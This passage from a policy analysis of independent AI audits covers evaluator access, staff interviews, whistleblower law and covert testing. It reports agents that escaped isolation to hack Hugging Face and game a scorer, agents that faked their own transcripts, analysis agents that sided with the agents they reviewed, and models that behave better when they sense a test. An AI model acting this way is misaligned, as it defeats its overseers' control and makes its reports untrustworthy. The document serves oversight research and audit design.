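Apollo's best evidence is an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers deleted passages of reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts could not have run either comparison. Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff looked for signs of test awareness in the model's activations and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%,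 compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to get, at minimum, the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tuning access, versions with weaker safeguards and all relevant tools. If the developer can suppress the model's awareness of being tested during its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to use the same method. More generally, it wants them to have whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. This last request is the hardest to refuse, because the developer has already built the tools and thought them worth using.

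The evidence is stronger for some items on the list than for others. The o3 experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning text, which a developer could offer without exposing any weights. The Mythos figures depend on activations, but they come from the developer's own measurements. They also rely on tools that interpret activations, and such tools can do badly outside the conditions they were trained in, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did. The true rate of unspoken awareness could be well above or below 6.5%.

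Deeper access changes the result when something has misled the shallower test. In the o3 experiment, the measured rate of misbehaviour nearly doubled. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both, the exercise doesn't show which mattered. In another study they cite, white-box detectors of deception only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

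In a fairness audit of a simple model, access to the model's internals would probably make the estimate slightly more precise without changing the verdict. Greater confidence is still useful when the verdict is that a model is safe. An evaluator who finds no failures in 500 runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, but one who finds none in 300,000 runs can.

Deeper access can also make auditors more confident without making their verdict more accurate. An auditor who checked a lie detector only on familiar lies would see a score of 0.99 and might declare with near certainty that a model is honest, even though the detector could be useless against the lies the model actually tells.

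### Protecting the weights

The main objection to deep access is that weights could leak. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't take the copy back. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors combined with weak protections.

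Shallower access also carries risks besides the misuse of versions without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that people can work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities.

Hurel and colleagues' framework draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its central table lists the types of access an evaluator might have and rates most of them as high, medium or low for each of several risks, such as theft, tampering, jailbreaks and logins that nobody cancels. Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest type. Sending prompts and seeing evaluation results are the least risky, though neither is risk-free, since someone could train a copy of a model on its answers.

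Google supported the project, and Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as only indicative. Many of their real-world cases, such as a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could expose private data, did not involve evaluators, so the table can't show how often outside testing leads to a leak. It is more useful for separating permission to read a model from permission to change it. An auditor who needs activations to look for signs of deception doesn't need permission to change the model. Fine-tuning changes the model, so that part of Apollo's list needs tighter controls than the rest.

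Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface, while the weights stay on the developer's servers and nobody can copy them. This would allow almost every white-box technique the paper lists.

Other designs control where the work happens. Brundage and colleagues point to the "clean rooms" that companies use in mergers, where a small team examines secret material in an isolated space and stays out of decisions that the material could influence. METR's arrangement at Anthropic, with company laptops and office space, is a looser version. Secure enclaves use protected hardware to hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried its enclave software with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that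 no customers used.

Hurel and colleagues add ordinary security measures, such as screening staff, setting logins to expire, and recording and reviewing evaluators' sessions. The recordings could undermine the audit. Brundage and colleagues want test environments to stop the developer from watching, because a developer that knows the questions can train its next model to pass them. The European Commission can have a provider's logging switched off, which addresses this problem but weakens security somewhat. A better compromise might be to let the developer log every attempt to copy files or access the weights, and leave the record of the tests with the auditor.

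An auditor using a supervised interface also relies on the developer for the evidence, because the developer runs the servers and could return activations from the wrong model. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing a single answer, but an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to detect the fakes. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 build a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the model customers use.

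## Access to staff, records and incident evidence

An auditor needs organisational access, meaning access to the company's documents, code, logs, incident records and employees, to check whether a developer's staff kept their promises about how to handle a model. The model's weights, checkpoints and training data are not enough. Risk assessments show what the company believed about a model, and when. Training records show what behaviour the company rewarded. Monitoring logs show what the model did once staff started using it, to the extent that the monitors detected it. Internal messages and interviews can show how people reached a decision, including objections left out of formal documents.

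### Claims that only records can settle

Suppose a developer's policy requires a risk assessment of every new model before staff start using it. If the assessment came a week late, the developer broke its policy, even if the model turned out to be harmless. Testing the model cannot reveal that breach. An auditor would need the version of the policy in force at the time, the date on the finished assessment, and the first entry for that model in the company's usage logs. Messages between staff might also show that somebody signed the assessment before the test results came in.

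Other common safety claims have the same problem.

| What the developer claims | Evidence an auditor needs | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| We assess risks before internal use | Dated assessments, usage logs, staff messages | Staff may have signed an unfinished assessment |
| We monitor all our internal AI agents | A list of every system where agents run, compared with the monitoring logs | The list may omit systems that nobody registered |
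| Training did not reward deception | Transcripts and rewards from the training runs | A sample may leave out the runs that matter |
| No model has tried to subvert our controls | Flagged incidents, raw transcripts, staff accounts | Attempts that nobody noticed won't be on the incident list |

Interviews are useful partly because auditors learn from them which records exist and can then ask for those records. But staff can't describe incidents they haven't noticed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while its agents were carrying it out, so interviews at the time would have revealed nothing about it.

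### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined a hack of Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let the three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, with two days planned on its premises. Wijk and colleagues started that evening with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts, along with the full set of 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the last day. They warned in their draft report that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

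On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure of seeing all the relevant activity. They also offered to continue with the data they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose this option, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask how it had put the existing data together.

OpenAI had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find culprits quickly, but it favours agents whose behaviour the company already knew to look for. To check what the search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the authors of only three among their transcripts. OpenAI's own search found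 the authors of six, and its check of a larger sample suggested that, after two visits, the investigators had transcripts covering roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack.

OpenAI then invited the investigators again, for 15 and 16 August, and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, much as they had proposed. They already had some of these, and their total came to about 1,300. When they repeated their test with 100 new messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

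The fuller transcripts filled gaps and corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. They also learned that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts by running a different command from the one recorded. They found at least 96 cases, all small in scale. A report published after the first visit would have missed this faking, which affects how far anyone can trust the transcripts.

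The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so their test of the data was especially useful. They looked for messages from one set of records in another, which let them measure how much was missing. Any auditor could run a similar test, for example by checking whether incidents that staff discuss in messages also appear in the official incident log. OpenAI deserves credit for repeating the test on a larger sample and acting on the result. But the investigators came back only because OpenAI invited them, and the published terms did not require it to.

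### What stayed out of reach

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents were using unapproved message boards during training in May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but both were outside the investigation's scope. The public's information about these events comes mainly from OpenAI, including a 37-page report that it published on the same day as the investigators' findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report beforehand, and their task did not include checking its claims.

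The investigation's scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many of them took orders from strangers on a message board, but the investigators could not follow this up. METR thinks such questions should be central. It proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones for the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, outsiders would do or at least review this work. They would need access to training records, which a company may guard more closely than transcripts of an attack that is already public. METR has also begun investigating Anthropic's incidents, according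 to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The investigators also could not rule out that agents had materially altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights on a system running the software that hosted the board. The investigators saw no successful deletions and thought material changes unlikely. To protect such evidence, a developer would have to copy its logs continuously to a place its agents can't reach.

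### Reading with unreliable help

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read at 250 words a minute. The three investigators had six days on the premises, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the material, summarise it and pick out passages for them to read. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

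The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote on X that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour. They did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches, including one for agents evading security checks.

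The investigators also worried about bias in their analysis agents, which tended to take the side of whichever agent they were reading about. One described an attacker that had hidden malicious code behind an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to report on its own conduct. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

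The report's main findings still have value, because the message board itself shows that the agents collaborated on a huge scale, and the investigators read many of its messages themselves. Findings that something did not happen are weaker. For example, the investigators found no agents that seriously considered whether to warn a human, and only a handful that thought about it briefly, but an AI reader could easily have missed a few stronger examples in so much text. Repeating the most important searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let a rival's model read its transcripts.

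### Who may speak to an evaluator

Talking to staff can save an evaluator much of this reading. Over the three visits, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming. The embedded evaluators who have started since then work under more formal rules, which differ sharply between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Employees may therefore discuss anything with the team except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture.

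OpenAI picks which of its staff may talk to Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must also go on record. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, defended the arrangement in December, saying that evaluators have contact with staff and that Apollo can ask for more access. Neither side has publicly named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

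Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or obtains an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the logs for that week, it can check the claim and publish what it finds. If the logs fall outside the models and periods agreed with OpenAI, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and OpenAI will learn from the request that somebody has mentioned the gap. Since OpenAI chose who could talk to Apollo and has a record of the formal conversations, it could probably work out who it was. An engineer may well foresee this and say nothing.

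The attestation rule would do much less harm at a company that gave evaluators wide access to records, because the evaluators could confirm most things themselves. At Anthropic, METR has internal tools similar to those of the company's risk staff, so it can follow up a remark without asking anyone to vouch for it. Apollo has a short list of people and a short list of records, and each limit makes the other more restrictive.

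### The October dismissals

OpenAI's staff had a reason to be careful before the pilots began. On 1 October 2026 the company said it had dismissed three people, whom reports named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

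Korbak, METR's main contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, said the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said it put nothing in writing and gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

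Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers also published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, saying that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

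OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI signed four of these contracts the next month, so the dismissals did not end its work with METR, as Balesni and Korbak had feared they would.

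Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the three mishandled, and employers often have good reasons to keep such matters private. The former employees have given specific accounts, but they have an interest in how people see their dismissal. Both sides agree that the way staff handled information when dealing with outsiders was at issue.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact without publicly explaining which rule he broke, so other staff can't easily judge what is safe to tell an evaluator, and the cautious choice is to say less. A written rule with defined exceptions, like Anthropic's, would help both staff and the company, which could point to the exception that someone had breached.

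### What whistleblower law protects

Two California laws might protect an AI company's employee who speaks up. One is the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers people who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaks trade-secret confidentiality. It also gives little help to an employee who worries that the company is doing something dangerous but legal.

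SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

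The protection has three limits that matter for audits:

- It covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices that a log has gone missing may not qualify.
- It covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to superiors or certain colleagues with power to investigate. An outside evaluator is not on the list, and neither is a journalist.
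- It protects employees, so an evaluator who loses access after an unwelcome finding gets nothing from it.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The law therefore protects a risk assessor who tells the attorney general that the company has broken its framework, but not one who tells METR the same thing, even in an office the company gave METR for this purpose.

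Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring might count as protected reports if he made them to the right people. He would have to show that he reasonably believed they disclosed a specific and substantial danger, which may be hard if he warned that the company was gradually losing a useful safety tool. His conversations with METR would not be protected in themselves.

EU law has a similar gap. Its whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act inside the company or to the authorities, but they protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. Legislators could close the gap by adding accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Until then, a developer could promise in its contract with the evaluator, and in its staff rules, not to punish anyone who answers an evaluator's questions in good faith and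 respects the listed exceptions. A September open letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers, includes protection from retaliation among its minimum conditions.

### Should interviews be private?

METR wants to interview staff without the company present. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and they are more likely to do so if their manager isn't listening. A company that picks the interviewees can also leave out people who disagreed with a decision, without lying. A British company's auditor does not have this problem because they may question any employee.

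Developers worry that staff who speak freely may mention a training method valuable to a rival, and that the evaluator may later work for that rival. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. An observer might catch a leak but would also discourage staff from speaking. The ban on working at two developers at once would inhibit staff much less, though it would strain a field with so few qualified people.

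The stronger objection is that staff accounts may be unreliable. An employee may know only part of the story, repeat a rumour or bear a grudge, and a company can't correct an account it never hears. Publishing a damaging claim from an unnamed employee would be unfair to the company, and readers would find the claim hard to weigh.

But that argument concerns what evaluators may publish, and OpenAI's rules also restrict who may talk to them. An evaluator could interview staff in private, treat what they say as leads, and publish only what the records confirm. The company would still be protected against rumours, and the engineer in the earlier example could mention the monitoring gap without the company learning who had raised it. The evaluator must be able to search the records without explaining each request, because asking for one week's monitoring logs would reveal almost as much as naming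 the engineer.

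## Announced and unannounced information-gathering

Information-gathering is overt when the developer knows that an audit is under way, and covert when the developer doesn't know that a user or visitor is an auditor. An embedded evaluator reveals something to the developer with every request for records. An evaluator who sends prompts to the public product from an ordinary account reveals much less, and the developer may never learn that anyone was testing.

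The agreements of autumn 2026 all provide for overt collection. Transluce's pilot in OpenAI's offices is about as overt as an audit can be.

### Who knows about the check

People tend to use "covert" as if it described one thing, but it runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Does the developer know? This depends on whether the people who can speak for the company have agreed to the check or heard about it.
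2. Do its staff know? Managers can agree to a check without telling the engineers or security staff whose work the auditor will examine.
3. Does the model behave as if it knows? Nobody has to warn a model. If a prompt looks like an exam question, the model may respond differently however secret the audit is.

| Case | The developer | Its staff | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid account used for testing | Doesn't know, unless the name or usage gives it away | Don't know | May react if the prompts look like a test |
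| Surprise visit agreed in advance | Knows a visit will come, but not when | Most don't know until it starts | Matters only if the visitors test a model |
| Test through a customer's product | Doesn't know, though the customer may | Don't know | May react less if the test resembles the product's normal use |
| Tip from an employee | Doesn't know, at least at first | Only the employee knows | No test takes place |

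The standard example of covert collection is testing a model through a paid account. This hides the audit from the developer's staff, but the model may recognise questions taken from a public benchmark, because other testers send it the same text.

Suppose a bank has built a chatbot on a developer's model and lets an auditor test it. The developer sees only the bank's usual traffic, so the test is covert from its side. But the auditor is testing the bank's instructions and filters as well as the model, so a bad answer could be the bank's fault.

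A surprise visit under a contract is overt because the developer has agreed to it, and unannounced because nobody at the company knows the date in advance.

An employee's tip can be overt or covert, depending on who receives it. If the employee contacts an outside group that the company has never dealt with, the information-gathering is covert. If the employee talks privately to an embedded audit team, the audit is still overt because the company knows who the auditors are, though it may not know about the conversation.

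### The argument for covert checks

The case for testing a product without warning rests on four premises:

1. The audited party can tell the audit apart from ordinary business.
2. It can show the auditor something different from what it sells.
3. It has a reason to do so.
4. The auditor can't see the difference from inside the announced test.

If all four hold, a good result in an announced test may show only how the audited party behaves during that test. The auditor has to compare it with a result from a check that the audited party did not recognise as a check.

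An audit can mislead the public even if the developer doesn't intend it to. If it routes evaluators to separate servers for security reasons, and those servers run a slightly different version, the result is as misleading as if the difference were deliberate. Intent makes the problem worse, but it matters mainly for predicting how hard the developer will try to hide the difference.

The conclusion also applies only to claims about the product as customers receive it. Showing that a model cannot do something requires deeper access than an anonymous customer has.

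"The audited party" can be the company or the model, and the evidence differs for each.

### Volkswagen, Llama 4 and swapped models

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 American diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test. The software checked signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and ran the full pollution controls only when these matched a laboratory test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

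All four premises held in the Volkswagen case. Inspectors could have repeated the official test for years without noticing the excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found them in 2014 by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Two Volkswagen models far exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly kept within it. The researchers were not trying to catch Volkswagen and did not hide their work, but the software could not recognise their test. This unannounced test revealed the excess emissions but not their cause. Volkswagen admitted the cause only after regulators used their legal power and refused to approve its next year's diesel cars without an explanation.

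Meta's Llama 4 is a milder case. When Meta released the models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta second, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The Maverick model that Meta released for download later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena could run both versions and publish the difference because the released weights were public. Outsiders could not have done that with a closed model.

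*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies model substitution, in which a company sells API access to one model but secretly runs another. The paper examines ways a provider might avoid detection, including random substitution, in which only some requests go to the other model, and benchmark evasion, in which the provider recognizes benchmark prompts and answers them with the advertised model. A provider may have a harmless reason for substitution, such as saving computing power, but the paper warns that even small changes to a model can affect its safety and invalidate benchmark results.

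*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer well-known models. It identified 17 providers and used two established methods to check model identity. According to the paper, passing both means only that the tests found no evidence of substitution, since a close enough imitation could also pass. The providers also switch their sources without notice, so a result may soon be out of date.

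*API-TAIL* (2026) tested a newer method that needs only the text a provider returns. It measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, while allowing for ordinary differences in settings. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider swapped 10% of responses, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

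Those are good results for such a hard problem, but an auditor should hesitate to accuse anyone based on one test. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, a single round of checks on 26 honest services would wrongly flag one or two of them. The method also requires knowing how likely the real model is to write each response, which outsiders usually can't calculate for a closed model.

None of these studies found a leading developer giving a safety evaluator a different model from the one it gave customers. They show that other providers have an incentive to swap models and that customers struggle to notice. The Llama 4 case shows that a major developer will enter a specially tuned version in a public comparison, at least when the rules don't clearly forbid it.

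### Models that recognise tests

The evidence that models themselves recognise tests is much stronger. In a 2025 study, reported in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, researchers gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which was which. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The models also guessed "test" too often.

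*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at Britain's AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer models and tests. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same scale. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Scores depend partly on which company's model wrote the real conversations, so small differences between models may mean little.

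The gap is widest in OpenAI's own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations, relying mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. In 26.8% of tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations, it remarked unprompted in its reasoning that somebody might be testing its alignment.

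A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly. The training cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations, but the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model realising it was being tested. Their experiment deleting o3's speculation about tests gave them reason to worry that it did.

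The problem has since made some tests hard to use. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo doubted the results would mean much without substantial further work. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, a page listing the organisation's work, records that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had seen by May 2026.

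For newer models, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so. cheema (2026) quotes the figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post. The tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% from Opus 5.5, 35% from Mythos 5.1 and 32% from Opus 5. cheema reasonably objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

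Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), comes close to comparing an announced test with an unannounced one. The researcher, peralice, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts an agent to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, which peralice chose because it had shown the most telling change in earlier tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

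Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment by researchers in India in which ten other models also obeyed rules more often when told that somebody might monitor their answers. The models, most of them older or smaller than the leading ones, had to choose between obeying a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. The increase was about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

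Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how the same models behaved in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The earlier evidence suggests the opposite, that models do better in announced tests, as Volkswagen's cars did.

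The models often misidentified the purpose of the test. They passed 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified it as a test of whether they respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when their reasoning identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. In a separate experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain Fable 5.2's response, since the line peralice added hinted at what the benchmark measured.

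Hsu and Arnesen matched tests with real cases only roughly, and they studied only six models, all from one company. Still, their result means an auditor can't correct for test awareness by assuming the real failure rate is always higher than the measured one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that tests can either overstate or understate the real rate. It also warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

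Keeping an audit secret from the company does not address this, because a model's response depends on what is in the prompt, not on whether the company knows about the audit.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

An auditor who suspects that a developer treats known evaluators differently can send some prompts from an account the developer knows is the auditor's and others from an ordinary account, then compare how often the model fails. If the true failure rates are 1% on announced tests and 3% on unannounced ones, how many prompts must each group contain for the auditor to detect the difference?

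Auditors usually decide a study's size by choosing a significance level and a level of power. At a 5% significance level, an auditor would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time if there were no real one. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and the usual standard is 80%. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, points them to this kind of power analysis when they choose a test.

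The standard approximation for the number of prompts in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.842 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.03:

- The first term is about 7.85.
- The term in square brackets, which reflects how much the results vary by chance, is 0.0099 + 0.0291 = 0.039.
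- The squared difference between the rates is 0.02² = 0.0004.

So *n* is 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 prompts in each group. The auditor would expect about 8 failures in the announced group and 23 in the unannounced one. With only 100 prompts in each group, the expected counts would be 1 and 3, and the chance of a statistically significant result would be under one in five. A common correction for small failure counts raises the requirement to about 860 prompts in each group.

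| Failure rates compared | Prompts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | About 765 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | About 7,800 |
| 7% and 34% (Fable 5.2 with and without the line) | About 31 |
| 53% and 57% (Fable 5.1 with and without the line) | About 2,400 |

Large differences are cheap to find. At the $2 a run assumed earlier, 1,530 prompts would cost about $3,000, while ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would cost $600,000. The cost rises quickly for rare failures, which are often the ones that matter most. It also rises when the grader misses failures. If the grader misses half of them, the measured rates fall to 0.5% and 1.5%, and each group needs about 1,550 prompts.

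Suppose the auditor finds 8 failures in one group and 23 in the other. Different prompts in the two groups, or an update to the model between the two tests, could have caused the gap. The auditor can rule out both explanations by sending the same prompts from both accounts on the same days. Since the model then sees the same text in both groups, its ability to recognize tests can't normally explain a gap either. The remaining explanation is a difference in how the company serves the two accounts, such as a different version, a different filter, or extra instructions added to one of them. To find out whether the model reacts to being tested, the auditor has to keep the account the same and change the prompt, as peralice did.

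### What covert testing can't reach, and what it costs

An auditor working covertly as an anonymous customer can test only what the company sells, not internal-only models or checkpoints from training, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. The auditor also cannot see raw reasoning or logs and has nobody to ask about a strange result. For the most serious risks, a covert audit would therefore be a poor replacement for an overt one.

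An evaluator can also lose a developer's trust by testing covertly. A developer that has given an evaluator a desk and a laptop would probably resent finding that the evaluator had also run an unannounced test, and might reasonably wonder what else it had not mentioned. Groups with no inside access to lose are therefore better placed to do covert testing, but then nobody holds both the covert and the inside results unless the groups agree to pool them.

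A developer's security team can mistake a covert auditor for a criminal, because someone checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack sends much the same prompts as someone planning one. Staff may close the account, waste days investigating it, or report it to the police. Covert testing may also be unlawful, and developers' terms of use often restrict it.

If the company restricts the account halfway through the test, the auditor is no longer measuring ordinary service. But sometimes the auditor wants to test whether the company notices. A developer that claims to detect people seeking help with weapons should notice several hundred requests for such help from one account. If nobody reacts, the auditor has learned something about the company's monitoring that a scheduled test might have missed.

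### Agreed but unannounced checks

Other industries get much of the benefit of surprise without deceiving the company. American investment advisers who hold clients' money or securities must in many cases have an independent accountant verify the assets once a year. The adviser agrees to this by contract, but the accountant chooses the date without warning and must vary it from year to year, so an adviser who has spent clients' money can't arrange to borrow it back for the day of the check.

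Banks do something similar for computer security. Under TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank published in 2018, testers attack a bank's live systems with its consent. A small control team at the bank knows about the exercise, but the staff who defend the systems do not. The control team can step in before the defenders call the police or shut down something important.

An AI developer could combine announced and unannounced testing. Its contract would let the evaluator buy ordinary accounts at any time over a set period, such as six months, and send kinds of prompts that both sides had agreed on in advance. The evaluator would leave the list of accounts with a third party. If the security team flagged an account as dangerous, the control team could ask the third party whether it belonged to the evaluator. Until then, nobody at the company would know which accounts were the evaluator's.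 The developer might still try to behave perfectly towards every new customer for six months, but those customers would then get the same service that the evaluator tested.

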